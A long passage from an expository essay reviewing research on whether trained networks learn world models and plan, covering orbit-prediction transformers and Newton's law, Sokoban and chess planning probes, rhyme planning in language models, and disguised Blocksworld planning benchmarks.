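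6. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state directly, and compare the results.

The measure in step 5 is

I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −min over h of E[ℓ(h(m_D(xᵢ)), m_D(xⱼ))]

where m_D is the copy fine-tuned on the small dataset D, E is the average over datasets, ℓ is the size of the error, and h is a rule for converting one answer into the other. In the orbit experiment h leaves the answer unchanged and ℓ is the squared error, so I is just minus the average squared difference between the two answers.

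Two planets in different solar systems can reach nearly the same state by different paths. A learner that relies on the state will give them nearly the same answer on every invented task. The probe therefore checks whether the network and the oracle treat the same pairs as similar, without requiring any particular answer to be correct.

The transformer did poorly. It often gave similar answers for systems in very different states and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

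The poor results weren't limited to cases where the network had no way to learn the masses. It couldn't have worked out a planet's mass from positions, because the mass has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier star, while the oracle was given the mass. But the researchers also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal how heavy they are, and it too did poorly. They had fine-tuned it on two labelled points from each path and tested it on the rest of the same path, which should have made the masses even easier to account for.

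### A false law of gravitation

Vafa and colleagues also tested directly whether the network had learned the law of gravity. They fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of the positions. They rescaled the forces so that the largest on each path had length one, which made the masses irrelevant. The network only had to learn that the force points to the Sun and how it weakens with distance. Its predictions were still poor, but a very crude method that copies from the two most similar labelled examples did well when it had the true state.

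The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict only the size of the force, on about 9,000 systems, and searched for a formula that matched its answers. Such a search is called symbolic regression. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of systems the search returned

F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂)

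and for another it returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance at all. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. When the researchers applied the same search to the crude method's predictions, it found the correct law every time.

They conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, which seems to be more than the formulas can support. According to the paper, the samples were different random points from one test set. If the network's answers are noisy, a search that has to return some formula, and can use sines and cosines, will probably return a different odd one each time. The experiment does show that the network's forces don't follow the inverse-square law, even after thousands of examples.

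### Othello, taxis and language models

The researchers also applied the inductive bias probe to simpler worlds, such as a line of positions where each sequence is a list of steps left and right. Networks had a strong bias towards the true position when the line had only a few positions, but the bias weakened as the researchers added more. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* reports that networks in the study did well on the simplest systems, but their performance fell quickly as the systems became more complex.

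In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on an 8×8 board. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on 20 million games, and the networks' top-ranked moves were nearly always legal. The probe gives one score for treating move sequences that lead to the same board alike and another for telling different boards apart, with 1 as a perfect score. The trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while a transformer not trained on any games scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, training did not improve the network's representation of the board.

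The researchers found that the networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When they fine-tuned one network to draw the board, it often drew the wrong board, but one that allowed exactly the right moves. We would expect this from the narrow-training argument, since training rewarded legal moves and the network learned as much of the board as it needed for them.

But training on games did help the transformer with a new task. After fine-tuning to judge which player had more pieces on the board, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that hadn't trained on games. A network can therefore score poorly on the probe and still benefit greatly from its earlier training on new tasks about the board, although networks with better scores tended to benefit more.

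A tendency to group states by their next moves doesn't show that a network lacks a world model. Vafa and colleagues had studied Manhattan taxi networks a year earlier, and Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in the one trained on random walks. For 91% of intersections, its internal representation was closest to the average for intersections with the same legal turns. This network also had a good map of the streets and used it. The grouping made it more reliable, because when it mistook one intersection for a similar one, the turn it chose was usually still legal. Other researchers had also found a representation of the board inside an earlier Othello-playing network.

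The earlier study also found that an Othello network trained on randomly generated games kept playing almost perfectly after forced detours, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. As with the taxi networks, the network trained on more varied and less purposeful examples was more robust.

Unlike all these networks, large language models have been trained on text about Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues gave three of them (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's coordinates at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them. The researchers told the models that the coordinates were those of a planet orbiting the Sun, but not that the other numbers were forces. Anyone who guessed an inverse-square law could have calculated all the missing values from one of the ten, because distance is the only quantity in the law that changes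 along an orbit. Most of the models' answers were poor.

This suggests that a model can have the law in its training data and still not recognise when to use it. But the test covered only five solar systems and required all 450 values in one answer, so some of the errors may have come from long arithmetic. All three models are also from 2025, and later ones might do much better.

### Three changes to the network

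In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network had failed and whether general changes could fix it. They changed how the network receives positions, how it handles its own errors, and how much of the past it can use.

Liu and colleagues began with the 7,000 bins. Before training, nothing in the network indicates that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501, because each bin starts as an unrelated random list of 768 numbers. They took the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released and looked for a simple way to read a bin's coordinate from its list. The best they found had an R² of about 0.86. Over a range of 100 AU, that is a typical error of about 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. A circle of positions came out as four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a network with such a poor map can't compute distances reliably, and so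 can't compute the force.

This explanation may be incomplete. The network predicted positions with errors far smaller than 11 AU, so it must have encoded them somehow. Liu and colleagues accept that the map could be stored in a form that could not be detected with their simple readout.

The bins, each about 0.014 AU wide, also hide much of the effect of gravity. In the weekly sequences, the bending term in Newton's rule is about 0.015 AU, or roughly one bin, for a planet at the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun. At 10 AU it is a hundredth of that. The simulated planets orbited at up to 42 AU, so for most of them three successive weekly positions would show no bend. At six-month intervals, a planet like the Earth goes halfway round its orbit between entries, which is far too long a step for Newton's rule. Under these conditions, fitting a curve to a long stretch of the path is a sensible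 way to predict a planet's position.

Liu and colleagues studied bins further by training small transformers on simple waves. They found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

where D is the number of training tokens and V is the number of bins. Using ten times as many bins makes the map's shortfall about 21 times larger, and it takes about 14 times as much data to make up for this. Giving each bin a list of more than about eight numbers hardly helped.

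Using continuous coordinates avoids the problem because nearby positions have nearby values. But a network trained this way on perfect records has to continue an orbit from its own slightly wrong outputs, and its errors soon send the predicted planet into the Sun or off to infinity. The researchers added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to correct errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than the best choice of bins at every amount of data tested. Without noise, they could do worse than bins when there was a lot of data, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had preferred bins.

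With these two changes, the network predicted orbits well but still did not learn Newton's law. When it could use 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the lengths of the ellipse's two axes, and a vector giving its orientation and elongation, with an R² of about 0.998. They recovered the force much less well. This suggests that the network made its predictions from the shape of the orbit, as Kepler did, rather than from the force.

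The third change was to let the network use only the last two positions, which is all that Newton's rule needs. The probes then recovered the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

An R² of 0.9 leaves 10% of the variation unexplained, while 0.999 leaves only 0.1%, so the difference is larger than it looks. Even the 0.9 for the force may not mean much, since the force always points toward the Sun and can be roughly estimated from the planet's position. Liu and colleagues describe the change from Kepler to Newton as a phase transition, but networks given intermediate amounts of history produced intermediate results, so the change was gradual.

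These probes show that the force can be read from the network's activity, but they don't show that the network uses it. Liu and colleagues don't report overwriting the force to see whether the predicted path bends accordingly, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi's position. Still, the network probably uses something like the force, because once it has two positions, the Sun's pull is the main thing left to compute.

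The task was also easier than the original. Every orbit had GM = 1, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the stars had masses between 0.5 and 5 times the Sun's, so a network that wasn't given the mass would need a third position to estimate the star's pull and predict the next position. The short-context network therefore learned how gravity changes with distance but had no chance to learn how it depends on mass.

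Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with Newton's mechanism could handle situations far outside its training, while one that fits curves could not. Pushing a planet in mid-orbit would test this directly. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) takes a related approach, examining how video models respond to forcing. Five models reproduced a correction to a pendulum's swing that made up only 0.74% of its squared displacement in short training clips, provided they saw two seconds of earlier motion. Networks can evidently learn parts of a law that contribute very little to the loss, at least in this simpler system.

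### Systems with physics built in

Other researchers had already recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbits by supplying much more of the physics. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used 30 years of data on the real solar system, recorded every half hour for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons (31 bodies in total).

Their network calculates a force between each pair of bodies. The program around it makes the two forces in a pair equal and opposite, adds up the forces on each body, and divides the total by a number that stands for the body's mass. Newton's second and third laws of motion are therefore built in. The researchers also randomly rotated the data during training so that no direction would be special. The network had to learn only the masses and how the force depends on them and on distance.

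A symbolic regression program then tested more than a hundred million formulas against the forces the network computed, and the best one had the form of Newton's law of gravitation. The masses the network had learned were off by about 9% on average. When the researchers replaced the network's force calculation with the formula and re-estimated the masses, the error fell to 1.6%. The error was largest for bodies that barely affect any others, such as small moons, because the data contain little information about their masses.

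The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from. The network's orbits drifted after several months, while the formula with the new masses was as accurate as Newtonian gravity over the three years of test data. Lemos and colleagues also point out that the formula should hold at any scale, whereas the network is accurate only on inputs like those in its training. So even with the laws of motion built in, the network had only a local approximation to gravity, and the general law came from a separate program that selected for simple formulas. The researchers acknowledge that the method needed its built-in knowledge to work.

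The results of such systems also depend on the targets they are given. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) applied AI Feynman to the orbit of Mars. AI Feynman uses a neural network to detect features such as symmetry, then splits the search for an equation into easier searches. The targets were the plane of the orbit, the Sun's central position and the equation of the path. These are Kepler's results, which can be recovered without inferring a force.

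### The failure and the repair

Vafa and colleagues' result is good evidence that accurate prediction isn't enough to produce the underlying law. This supports the narrow-training argument, and Liu and colleagues' experiments strengthen that support. Their networks with a long history of positions predicted the later course of an orbit better than those limited to two positions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose the length of the history by predictive accuracy would therefore have chosen a Keplerian network, which fits an ellipse to past positions.

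The repair is evidence against a difference in kind. An ordinary transformer learned to represent the force almost perfectly without force labels in its training or laws of motion built into its design. It used the same learning method as the Keplerian network, and its representation changed gradually as its history became shorter. So if the orbit network lacked a mechanism, it was one that gradient descent can build in a transformer.

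It is less clear how general the repair was. Continuous coordinates and noisy training would be reasonable choices in many domains, but Liu and colleagues limited the history to two positions knowing that Newton's equation needs only the present position and velocity. Someone facing an unknown law would not know how many positions to use. Still, this hint is much smaller than the laws of motion that Lemos and colleagues supplied, and it reflects a preference for local causes that is common across physics.

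Changes unrelated to physics also affect which model a network learns. On the Manhattan routes, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that adding layers to a transformer helped substantially, while widening the layers hardly helped. Beckmann and colleagues examined networks of this deeper type and found that one trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn had a better street map than a similar network trained only to predict turns. Their probes identified the next intersection correctly in 94.8% of cases for the first network and 81.9% for the second. The failure of one design is therefore weak evidence about what all networks would learn from the same data.

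The argument that the concepts of cause and resource would help with planetary orbits applies to networks that have already learned those concepts on ordinary tasks. Apart from the language models, none of the networks tested on orbits had learned them. The others started from random weights and were given only lists of positions or a few physical quantities. Their failures show how hard it is to get from positions to a force without the concepts, but can't show that the concepts would not have helped, so they test the argument only in part.

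The Keplerian network came close to one of the argument's steps. When GM is fixed, the length of an ellipse's long axis determines the planet's total orbital energy per unit mass, which stays constant as the planet's height and speed change. A network that represents that length almost perfectly has in effect found this conserved total, even though its training included nothing that could be used up. But nothing in that training would lead it to connect the total with fuel, or to predict that an engine burn would change it.

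Researchers could test this more fully by training one of two similar networks on varied tasks involving causes and limited resources, then training both on the same small set of orbits. If the concepts carry over, the network with the earlier training should need fewer orbits to learn to predict the effect of a push. Language models have already learned such concepts, as well as the textbook law of gravity, so researchers who want to see them discover something have to change the physics. Some have done this by giving language-model agents simulated worlds with altered gravity.

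## What is found inside networks that plan

The orbit networks only made predictions, so they can't show whether narrow training produces planning. Researchers have looked inside several networks that must choose actions, in puzzles and board games, to see how they do it.

### Three tests for a plan

Three kinds of evidence together make a good case that a network is using a plan:

1. **Reading.** A simple probe can read the network's future actions from its present activity, and does so better than a probe that sees only the network's input.
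2. **Editing.** Changing the future actions recorded in that activity changes what the network goes on to do, in the way the edit predicts.
3. **Time.** The plan improves if the network computes for longer before it acts.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so reading alone isn't enough. Adding editing isn't enough either, because Alice, who knows her town only as lists of turns, would pass both tests. Anyone who could see her list would know where she will turn, and anyone who altered it would send her somewhere else. But an extra minute's thought wouldn't help her, whereas Beth might use it to find a quicker road on her map. The time test therefore helps to rule out a stored list. It can't rule out a slow heuristic, so it also helps to observe the network replacing one plan with a better one.

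### A Sokoban player with no planning module

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a warehouse keeper pushes boxes onto marked targets. The keeper can't pull boxes, so one wrong push, such as into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks on 900,000 Sokoban levels, all on a 10×10 grid with four boxes. They used model-free reinforcement learning, which gives the network neither the rules of the game nor a procedure for looking ahead.

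The main network has three layers, and each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. To update a square's numbers, a layer combines them with the numbers for neighbouring squares. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move and keeps its numbers from one move to the next. It therefore has somewhere to build a plan, but nothing in its design requires it to build one.

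After a billion steps of training, this network solved 99% of levels it had never seen. Three rival designs with built-in planning structures solved 84%, 57% and 56%. The network lost only 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven boxes. When the researchers made it wait up to ten steps before its first move, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, so it passed a version of the time test. Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour alone, so a large collection of heuristics could have been producing the same results.

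### Routes drawn on the board

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a network of the same design. They guessed that it would plan square by square. For each square, they used one probe to read the direction from which the keeper would next step onto it, and another to read the direction in which the keeper would next push a box off it. Either probe could also output "never".

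Each probe was given only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer, yet it did far better than a probe given the board itself. When the researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The arrows also show how the plan develops. The network starts routes at both the boxes and the targets and extends them towards each other, often several at once. It also revises routes. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a short corridor, where the box would have cut the keeper off from another box and its target. A few updates later, the arrows showed a longer route for the box. In other levels, the network first planned to push two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them.

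For the editing test, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without edits, the network took the short route. They then added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the network went on to solve the whole level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Keeper's route | Keeper's route, random patterns | Box's route | Box's route, random patterns |
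|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probes' patterns worked much more often than random patterns, which sometimes worked too, presumably because a large enough disturbance can divert the network from its usual route.

The network also passed the time test. When it waited for five steps at the start of a level, the routes decoded from its activity increasingly matched its later moves. During training, waiting began to help the network at about the same time that probes could first decode its routes reliably.

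The researchers tested these edits on simple levels they had made by hand. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested similar edits on difficult levels from the standard collection. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps ahead. Editing the direction of a push had the intended effect 49% of the time on average, or 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. Editing the keeper's direction worked only 7% of the time on average, which suggests that the network mainly plans the boxes' routes and fits the keeper's walk around them.

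When edits failed, the network tended not to make a push that would have stranded a box against a wall, and once the researchers stopped editing, it usually went back to a better plan. We would expect a planner to behave this way, but a simpler possible explanation is that the researchers had edited only one square, and the others still held parts of the old plan.

### Pacing up and down

Early in a level, the same network sometimes moves the keeper in a circle without touching a box. This looks like a mistake, because every step incurs a small penalty.

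Taufeeque and colleagues found that moving in circles mostly gave the network more time to plan. While it circled, its planned routes grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37 at matching moments in other levels. Forcing it to wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it did that instead of much of its circling.

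Waiting helps because it prevents greedy moves. The network could solve some levels only with six extra steps. Without those steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. Training therefore produced both a plan that improves with time and a habit of waiting, even though it rewarded only moving boxes and finishing levels.

### How a route grows

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced much of this process to individual weights. They could read the plan directly from the network's channels, without probes. Of the 96 channels (32 numbers per square in each of three layers), 59 hold parts of the plan. For example, a high value in one channel means that a box on that square will go right.

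Suppose a box is in an open row, four squares to the left of a target. In a simplified version of the process, the network marks "push right" on the box's square and on the square just before the target. One set of weights copies marks one square to the right, and another copies them one square to the left. A single update then fills the two squares in between, completing the route.

If a wall blocks a route, the network gives that square a negative value. The weights that extend routes then carry the negative value back along the route and erase the route, so one that turns off earlier can replace it. Where two routes would push a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

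The researchers checked these steps by interfering with them. In one level, they changed the negative values near a wall to positive ones, and the network planned a route through the wall. On 512 levels, the same change prevented the erasing in 85% of cases for channels that hold distant moves, and in 49% for channels that hold moves in about the next ten steps. Wiping the memory of the 59 plan channels between steps reduced the share of levels solved by 58%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Four more networks, trained from different starting weights, developed the same main structures.

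Does this count as planning? In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search, because they couldn't find a stored value for each plan. Their later work suggests that they missed it because the strength of a route largely serves as its value. The weights that extend routes also encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of a world model. The network visibly uses this model, whereas Richens and colleagues' theorem concerns models that an observer could extract from behaviour.

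However, the network compares routes crudely. It usually picks short routes, but only because they tend to connect first. When the researchers gave it two unfinished routes, each two squares from completion, it picked the 13-square route over the 7-square one. They also couldn't explain what determines when it switches from one box to another, or why moving an irrelevant obstacle slightly sometimes changes its plan.

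Suppression between rival directions developed more gradually during training than the researchers' measure of it suggests. They used the formula (s − c) / (|s| + |c|), where s is how strongly a direction supports itself and c is how strongly it supports its rivals. The result jumped from −1 to +1 at around 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. But the formula gives +1 whenever s is positive and c is negative, however small both are. The weights were close to zero for the first 10 million steps and kept growing long after the jump.

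### Altered levels and larger boards

Bush and colleagues also tested the network on levels unlike any in training. It made plans for levels with five or six boxes, and it changed its plans when walls appeared or disappeared partway through a level. It even planned routes from boxes to targets on boards with no keeper, where it could do nothing, though it sometimes lost these plans later.

The network's output layer accepts only a 10×10 grid, so Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a simple probe for the next action to test the network on larger boards. Without retraining, the rest of the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10×10 in both directions, compared with 221 of 486 levels no larger than those in training. Some of the levels it solved had three to four times the area of the training boards.

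The network failed on larger boards because the values that mark a route fade as the route gets longer, and training had made the weights strong enough only for small boards. On levels made of one long zigzag corridor, it succeeded up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16, no matter how much time it had. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 extended its success to 25×25, although larger multipliers could make the plan chaotic.

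This partly supports the first step of the narrow-training argument, that training does nothing to build a mechanism useful only on other tasks. Training didn't reward strong weights, and the network didn't have them. But its method was general enough to work on much larger boards with only a little amplification.

### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a program that tries out sequences of moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass. They used tactical puzzles with one best line of play, in which the first move is hard to find without considering later ones, and focused on puzzles that the network solved.

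In these positions, a simple probe could read the move that the network should make after its opponent's reply with 92% accuracy. For the editing test, the researchers replaced the activity at a single square with activity from a slightly different position, which did unusual damage when that square was where the later move would land. They also found attention heads (components that carry information between squares) that linked the later move's landing square back to the first move's landing square.

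The edits show that the choice of first move depends on information about the later move. They are weaker evidence than the Sokoban edits because they disrupt the look-ahead instead of giving the network a different sequence of moves to follow. The time test doesn't apply, since a single pass always goes through the same number of layers.

Jenner and colleagues claimed look-ahead only for certain positions. Cruz (2025) supports this limit, finding in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that look-ahead varies greatly from one position to another. It reached up to seven moves ahead, used similar mechanisms at each distance and covered more than one line of play.

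*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the network "forgets", meaning that the right move leads partway through the layers but not at the end. It concludes that the look-ahead still runs on these puzzles but learned preferences override it. Ruthenis had suggested that heuristics might often override a weak general planner, and something similar evidently happens with a chess-specific one. A network that blunders may therefore have planned correctly, so bad moves alone are poor evidence that it can't plan.

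### A board without a plan

A network can model a board well without planning moves on it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to continue Othello games with legal moves. Probes could read the current board from the network's activity, and when the researchers edited this internal board, the network's moves changed accordingly.

These results resemble those of the reading and editing tests, but they concern the present position and not future actions. Whether a move is legal depends only on the current board, so the network had no reason to look ahead, and these experiments give no evidence that it did. (The inductive bias probe gave a much less favourable picture of such networks' boards.)

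The Othello work also shows how easily a probe can miss something. Li and colleagues needed complicated probes because simple ones gave poor results. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that simple probes work well if they are trained to detect whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white. So a probe may fail to find a plan just because the researchers defined the plan in the wrong terms.

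### Choosing the rhyme first

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents candidate rhymes before it starts a line of verse, even though it writes one token at a time. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Patterns of activity for candidate rhymes, including "rabbit", were already present at the line break between the two.

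When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The same edits had no effect at other positions. So the model had chosen the last word before writing the line that led to it, which passes the reading and editing tests. The time test is hard to apply because a model makes one pass for each token, and if it wrote notes first, the plan would be in the text as well as in its internal activity.

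In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a model plans only if its representation of a future word both causes the model to write that word and shapes the words before it. Their simplest example is a sentence that should end in "an accountant". In models that plan, a representation of "accountant" causes the model to choose "an" instead of "a" before it writes "accountant".

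They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The ability to plan grew with size, and models with 4 to 8 billion weights had the beginnings of the mechanism even though they did less well. In rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. The behaviour of Claude 3.5 Haiku may therefore not be typical of smaller models.

Other studies also find that planning increases with model size, but they differ on the size at which it starts. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports weak signs of planning in even the smallest models it covers, for both rhymes and answers to questions. It also finds more planning in models trained to follow instructions.

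In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared how well probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break and at the first word after it. A large advantage for the line break suggests that the model prepares the rhyme there. In Google's Gemma-3 models, the advantage rose from 0.11 with 1 billion weights to 0.38 with 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model had a clear advantage. Ma and Rui say this pattern is consistent with an emergent property of larger models. But the Gemma figures look smooth, and a small effect that grows smoothly would also go unnoticed until it exceeded the measurement error.

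In the editing test, Ma and Rui found that only the largest Gemma, of all these models, causally relied on the rhyme information at the line break. The other models may have information about the rhyme that they don't use, or they may use it at another position. The second explanation is quite plausible, because *What's the plan?* found that different models use different positions for their rhymes.

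### Whether the planner is tied to its domain

The Sokoban network learned to plan even though it was trained on only one game, with one board size and one number of boxes. The second step of the narrow-training argument, that heuristics are enough for closely similar tasks, fails here because Sokoban levels look alike but a small change to a wall can change the whole solution. This fits Yudkowsky's suggestion about narrow but hard tasks.

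Training on many levels and having a memory laid out like the board probably both helped. When Guez and colleagues trained networks on only 1,000 levels, the networks did worse even on those levels. A similar recurrent network whose memory lacked this layout solved only 74% of test levels. The layout can't be the whole explanation, though, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a common type of network that has no memory between moves.

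Narrow training can produce a planner, but someone who believes in a difference in kind can still argue that this planner works in only one domain and that abstract planning needs a different sort. The Sokoban network's weights support this position. The rule that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right is built into the weights that extend routes. If boxes instead slid until they hit something, as they might on ice, the network would presumably still extend its routes one square at a time. It has no input for rules, so it could learn the new one only through more training.

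In Ruthenis's terms, the network has a planning algorithm that can use only one model. This closely matches the intermediate case that Yudkowsky allowed, a system that reasons about causes in a single domain. The same design did well in other games, and Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of plans in one of them, a simplified Pac-Man. But each game required separate training, as with the algorithms behind AlphaGo. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

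However, much of the machinery has little to do with boxes. Working from both ends, erasing dead ends and letting rival routes suppress each other would suit many problems. Only the extension step contains the rule about pushing. If a network trained on both ordinary floors and ice, and could see which it was on, gradient descent might more easily produce one planner whose extension step depends on the floor than two separate planners. Through a small change to existing parts, the network would then have begun to treat a rule as an input, which planning from a description requires.

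An experimenter could check this with the editing test by overwriting the network's record of the floor in the middle of a level, changing "ordinary" to "ice", and seeing whether its planned routes changed to match. If the same edit worked across several games with different rules, the network would have one planner for all of them. Separate weights for each game would favour a difference in kind. AdA, the XLand agent that learned in a world with changing rules, would be a good subject.

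Language models are the more important case, because a single network already works in many domains and anyone can describe the ice to it in a sentence. *What's the plan?* notes that rhyming circuits in different models are similar enough to suggest a general mechanism. But this evidence covers only one task, and the dispute is about whether a single model uses the same planner across many tasks. Choosing a rhyme also requires much less than planning a route, since it depends only on which words could lead up to "rabbit", and the choice changes nothing in the world. To show that a language model has a general planner, researchers would have to find components that represent its goal both when it writes a couplet and when it moves boxes, and show that editing them redirects its behavior in both tasks.

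## Planning tests with unfamiliar puzzles

Companies keep the weights of most of the strongest language models private, so outside researchers can't search them for a planner. They can still test which puzzles the models solve. But a language model's training data includes a huge number of puzzles with their solutions, so a correct plan may come from memory.

### The same puzzle in other words

Researchers can make a puzzle harder to solve from memory by changing its words but keeping its structure. They have mostly done this with Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges lettered blocks on a table. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it back down, stack it on another block or unstack it. It holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it.

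Suppose block C is on block A, and block B is next to them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Anyone who works on the two halves of the goal separately has to undo the first to complete the second. If A goes onto B first, B can't move to C until A comes off again. If B goes onto C first, A is under both of them and can't move until they come off.

In a disguised version, the solver reads that C envies A, that B and C are ripe, that A and B are northern, and that the day is calm. The goal is for A to envy B and for B to envy C. The rules are:

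| Action | Allowed if | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greet x | x is ripe and northern, the day is calm | x is late | x is ripe, x is northern, the day is calm |
| Forgive x | x is late | x is ripe, x is northern, the day is calm | x is late |
| Lend x to y | x is late, y is ripe | x envies y, x is ripe, the day is calm | x is late, y is ripe |
| Rescue x from y | x envies y, x is ripe, the day is calm | x is late, y is ripe | x envies y, x is ripe, the day is calm |

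The shortest plan has six steps in either wording:

| Step | Ordinary wording | Disguised wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Rescue C from A |
| 2 | Put down C | Forgive C |
| 3 | Pick up B | Greet B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Lend B to C |
| 5 | Pick up A | Greet A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Lend A to B |

Swapping the words turns any plan for one version into a plan for the other. A program that searches the possible states (only 22 for three blocks) performs the same search on both versions, while one that looked up stored solutions by their wording would find none for the disguised version.

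Some methods of judging a puzzle's difficulty also ignore its wording. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested an old method that estimates the length of a plan by ignoring whatever an action undoes. It gives five steps instead of six for the example above, because the hand still counts as empty after lifting C and never has to put it down. The estimates had a rank correlation with the true shortest length of 0.89 in ordinary Blocksworld and 0.92 in a disguised version.

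### PlanBench

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, and his colleagues began giving disguised Blocksworld problems to language models in the early 2020s. They disguised the problems either deceptively, by replacing terms with unrelated real words, as above, or randomly, by replacing them with meaningless strings. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3 did not find the shortest plan for any of 600 deceptively disguised problems, and a version trained to follow instructions found it for eight.

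The group later tested GPT-4 on *PlanBench* (2022), its set of planning tests. The model solved 26 of 600 problems in the deceptive disguise and 12 of 600 in the random one, far fewer than in ordinary wording. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 probably solved the ordinary problems by pattern matching, since a model that reasoned should have done about as well when the words changed.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the 600 ordinary problems, which have three to five blocks and need 2 to 16 steps. It solved 52.8% in the deceptive disguise and 37.3% in a new random disguise, on which earlier models had scored zero. In another domain, with more possible actions at each step, it solved 94% of 200 ordinary problems and 52% of disguised ones. The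 classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 deceptively disguised problems in about a quarter of a second each.

Kambhampati attributes the earlier results to language models retrieving plans. Given a problem, a model produces something like the plans it has read for similar-sounding problems, without working out whether each step is possible. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) calls this "approximate retrieval" and doubts that it could be enough for planning in general. It also argues that if a model could instead combine steps of reasoning, telling it which disguised word stands for which ordinary one should remove most of the difference, because it could translate the problem, solve it and translate the plan back. A model like o1 has room to work out such a translation for itself before it answers, which may partly explain why it did so much better.

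People also do worse on disguised problems. In 1985 the psychologists Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon studied versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The versions had the same structure but different stories, and some took people 16 times as long as others. Few people would conclude from this that the easy versions are solved by recalling the answers. Familiar words make it easier to remember the rules and notice mistakes, which can help a planner with limited memory.

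This reply is more convincing for o1 than for GPT-4. In a ten-step plan, raising the chance of an error at each step from about 0.2% to 6% would be enough to lower o1's score from 97.8% to 52.8%. So the disguise could have made o1's planning less reliable without removing it. GPT-4's scores of 4% and 2% give much less evidence of planning. GPT-4 also had to begin its plan almost immediately, whereas Kotovsky's subjects could spend longer on the harder versions.

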